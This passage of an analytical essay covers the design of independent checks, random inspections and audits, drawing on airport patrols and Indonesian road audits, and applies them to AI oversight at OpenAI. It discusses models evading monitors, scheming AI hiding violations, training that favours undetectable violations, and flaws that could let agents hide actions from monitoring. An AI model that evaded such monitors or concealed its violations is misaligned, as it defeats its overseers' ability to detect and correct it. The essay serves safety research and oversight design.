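
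Of the 100 programs the model wrote in the earlier example, 60 were correct, 36 had errors that the rater caught and four had errors that she missed. Suppose a second engineer misses one error in ten because of blind spots unrelated to the rater's. If the company trains the model on the rater's approval alone, 6.25 per cent of its programs will be wrong, and the second engineer will catch nine tenths of them. If the company trains it on the approval of both, the model will make only errors that both miss, so neither will catch any. Either way, about 0.7 per cent of the programs that reach users will be wrong.

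Keeping the second engineer out of training lets the company find out that the rater has blind spots, because this engineer rejects nearly 6 per cent of the model's programs. If both had trained the model, they would approve every program, and the company could not tell whether 0.7 per cent or 7 per cent were wrong.

OpenAI applies the idea to a model's chain of thought. Its training guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that the automatic graders that score a model's work should not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the graders could see it, a model might earn a better score by writing innocent-looking reasoning and cheating anyway.

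Models seem to have less control over their reasoning than over their answers. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave more than 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word. The models followed them between 0.1 and 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 to 69.3 per cent for their final answers. The study doesn't show that hiding reasoning from graders caused the difference. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to.

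Developers can also feed test results back into training. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authority. The company hopes to train the same base model further, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Retraining is a sensible response, but developers who retrain until a model passes are selecting for models that pass. Suppose a final test has a 5 per cent chance of missing each unsafe model, independently of the others. If developers submit 20 unsafe versions, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

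### Inspections that nobody can predict

Random inspections can deter violations even if they rarely catch any. Suppose a violator gains 1 from a violation that inspectors miss and loses 20 from one they catch, and an inspection detects half of violations. If inspectors examine a randomly chosen share q of cases, they catch a violation with probability q/2, so the violator can expect to gain

(1 − q/2) × 1 − (q/2) × 20 = 1 − 10.5q.

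This is negative if q exceeds 1/10.5, so inspecting just over 9.5 per cent of cases is enough to deter the violator. At that rate, inspectors would catch only about one violation in 20.

Inspection deters only if the violator doesn't know which half of violations it detects. A violator who knows the inspectors' blind spot can always gain 1, however often they inspect. Inspection also fails to deter if a successful violation is worth more than 20, because even inspecting every case leaves the violator an even chance of success.

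Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used randomised patrols since August 2007. They can't guard everything all the time, and Pita, Jain and colleagues point out in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that adversaries can observe and exploit patterns in what they guard and when. The police used to set up one vehicle checkpoint a day, leave it there all day and choose the roads in a fixed, repeating order. Now a program called ARMOR randomly chooses the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, giving more weight to more valuable targets.

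A simple case shows why the weights matter. Suppose one dog team guards two terminals, and an attack on an unguarded terminal does 2 units of damage at the larger and 1 at the smaller. If the team always guards the larger terminal, the attacker can do 1 unit of damage at the smaller. If the team chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker can expect to do 1 unit at the larger. If the team chooses at random with a two-thirds chance of guarding the larger, even an attacker who knows the odds can expect to do only two thirds of a unit at either.

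*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence for ARMOR. In ARMOR's mathematical model, three dog teams on weighted schedules did better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. ARMOR's schedules also did better in laboratory games where people played the attacker. The evidence from the airport is weaker, partly because nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented. Police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, and a larger budget had also paid for more checkpoints.

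ARMOR appeared on television and in newspapers, and Taylor and colleagues say that knowing about it doesn't make it less effective. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which dates from 1883 and holds that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The enemy may well learn the design eventually, and a key is much easier to change than the design.

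A random draw works like a key, since an attacker can't use yesterday's result to predict today's. A reviewer's blind spots are more like the design, because she can't replace them once they are found. A withheld test falls in between, because the company can keep the questions secret, but each use may reveal something about them, so it has to keep writing new ones. Secrecy also doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested.

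### What deterrence depends on

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In areas he chose at random, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely come. Elsewhere, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent, and the finished roads didn't account for 27.7 per cent of the money that villages reported spending on them.

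The threat of an audit reduced missing funds by about eight percentage points. Estimates ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the method and the parts of the projects covered, and the smallest was not statistically significant. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did not differ significantly from those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat itself caused the reduction.

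Almost 20 per cent of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions were rare. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing funds in their villages to about 6 per cent.

An AI system may have nothing comparable to lose. A penalty deters a system only if the system expects it, cares about it and changes its behaviour to avoid it. Developers can shut a system down or retrain it, but they can't be sure that it would treat either as a loss, let alone one 20 times as large as its gain. Threatening to replace a system adds little if developers already plan to replace it in a few months. Deterrence also doesn't apply to errors selected by training if the system never decided to make them.

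Training can discourage violations even if the system fears nothing, but only violations that inspections detect. Suppose developers inspect 10 per cent of cases during training and use the gains and losses above as rewards. A violation that inspections always detect earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so training discourages it, while one that they never detect earns 1 and is encouraged. If the two kinds were equally common at first, inspections would detect half of the violations in the cases they covered, as in the game, but training would gradually replace the detectable violations with undetectable ones.

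A system that responds to the risk of detection may hide its violations better rather than commit fewer. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* compares scheming to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. To an outside observer, he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more effective.

Random inspections can still catch a system that they don't deter. If inspectors examine a random 10 per cent of cases and have a 50 per cent chance of detecting each violation in them, a system that commits 50 violations has a 92 per cent chance of being caught. But a system that needs only one violation has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection.

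### Few attempts and a lasting record

An adversary with unlimited attempts will eventually get past two checks that each miss 5 per cent of errors through lapses. That is no longer certain if a failed attempt can lead the company to shut the system down. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes both checks, here 0.0025, and let r be the chance that reviewers recognise a failed attempt as deliberate. If the company shuts the system down as soon as they do, the chance that it ever succeeds is

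s / (s + (1 − s) × r).

The figure is 2.4 per cent if reviewers recognise one failed attempt in ten, and 20 per cent if they recognise one in 100. With only one check and one failure in ten recognised, it is 34 per cent. Most of the benefit of the second check therefore depends on reviewers asking whether an error they have caught was an accident, instead of just sending the work back for correction.

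A limit on attempts is harder to enforce on an AI system than on a person, because a company may run thousands of copies of the system. If each copy can try once, the system gets thousands of attempts. The company has to count failures across all the copies and stop every copy when it recognises a failure as deliberate.

A record lets investigators discover an attempt that nobody recognised at the time. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing records of agents' activity so that nobody can alter them later. But this doesn't help if an action is never recorded. Two non-profit groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one could have let agents hide some of their actions from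 monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Somebody also has to read the record. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

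### Evidence the system doesn't control

Olken could measure missing funds because he used evidence independent of the villages' accounts. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, an amount that forged receipts couldn't change. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages.

Such evidence can be expensive and imprecise. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so Olken also had test roads built to measure normal losses. The owner of the evidence may also refuse access, as when some villages that had laid asphalt would not let the engineers break it.

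Evidence can still be useful when the officials being checked control it. Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing, whereas the auditors' scores for physical construction did not predict how much was missing. But auditors would presumably learn less from paperwork that officials had prepared more carefully.

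Who collects the evidence can also matter. In another part of the experiment, Olken gave villagers anonymous forms for comments on the project. The forms reduced missing funds only when schools handed them all out, so that village officials couldn't steer them to their supporters.

People who check an AI system can look for similar evidence. If it keeps a company's books, they can compare its totals with statements that come directly from the bank. If it writes a program, they can run the program instead of relying on its explanation. Waiting to see what happens is less useful when harm is delayed or irreversible. The backdoor in XZ Utils, for example, might have caused no visible harm until an attacker used it.

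### Looking where the other checks don't

A tailored check is strong where the others are weak, but an adversary can move to another weakness. In the villages Olken studied, reported prices were almost the same as the prices surveyors found, so a second check on prices would have found almost nothing. Practically all the missing money came from inflated quantities, and Olken points out that prices are much easier to verify than quantities.

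The threat of audits may also have shifted jobs on the project towards officials' relatives. Auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who was hired. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials became about eight percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. Overall, 30 per cent of households had someone working on it.

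Officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Olken considers favouritism more likely, partly because hiring did not increase significantly among people with many other social ties, but he calls the evidence suggestive. Even if he is right, the audits still reduced missing funds. To keep up with the officials, an auditor would then have to check hiring, and later any other method they adopted in its place.

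### OpenAI's guidelines and its outside evaluators

OpenAI's guidelines are a step towards safety cases, which engineers use to argue that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. In September OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the trained model. thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be far better than current practice.

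Also in September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

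Neither the guidelines nor the evaluations fully have all five features:

| Feature | OpenAI's training guidelines | OpenAI's outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Results stay out of training | Partly: graders don't see reasoning, but they penalise the cheating they detect | Partly: Apollo will publish reports, but Goodfire will help correct models during training |
| Unpredictable | Weakly: developers track whether models recognise tests | Partly: METR can choose what to investigate in one assessment, but Apollo must agree its questions with OpenAI |
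| Few attempts that leave a trace | Partly: nobody can alter the records, and an alarm can pause a run | Partly: Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, but OpenAI may request redactions |
| Evidence outside the system's control | Partly: the records show what agents did, provided that agents can't avoid them | Partly: the evaluators can test models themselves, but OpenAI controls much of the other evidence |
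| Aimed at what other checks miss | Yes: developers attack their own containment to find gaps | Yes: METR and Transluce will look for what OpenAI's own tests miss |

The evaluators check both the company and its models, and the features may hold for one but not the other. A model has no say in Apollo's agreement, so it may be unable to predict Apollo's tests even though OpenAI knows what they will cover. The guidelines don't address the company's own conduct in the same way, because OpenAI applies them itself.

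The biggest weakness in the check on OpenAI is that the company controls the evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If other employees approach the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also said talking to employees helps evaluators find their own blind spots.

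Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers. That is a fair objection to calling the evaluations independent, but a limited check can still find real flaws. METR and Redwood's earlier review did, even though OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and OpenAI could redact what they published.

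The new terms for Apollo also make it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result without leaving a trace. OpenAI has agreed not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. In the earlier review, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

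Goodfire's work has a different limitation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This may make the models safer, but if developers keep adjusting a model until Goodfire's tools find nothing wrong, a clean result will no longer be good evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI would then need to examine the model with another method that had not been used to correct it.
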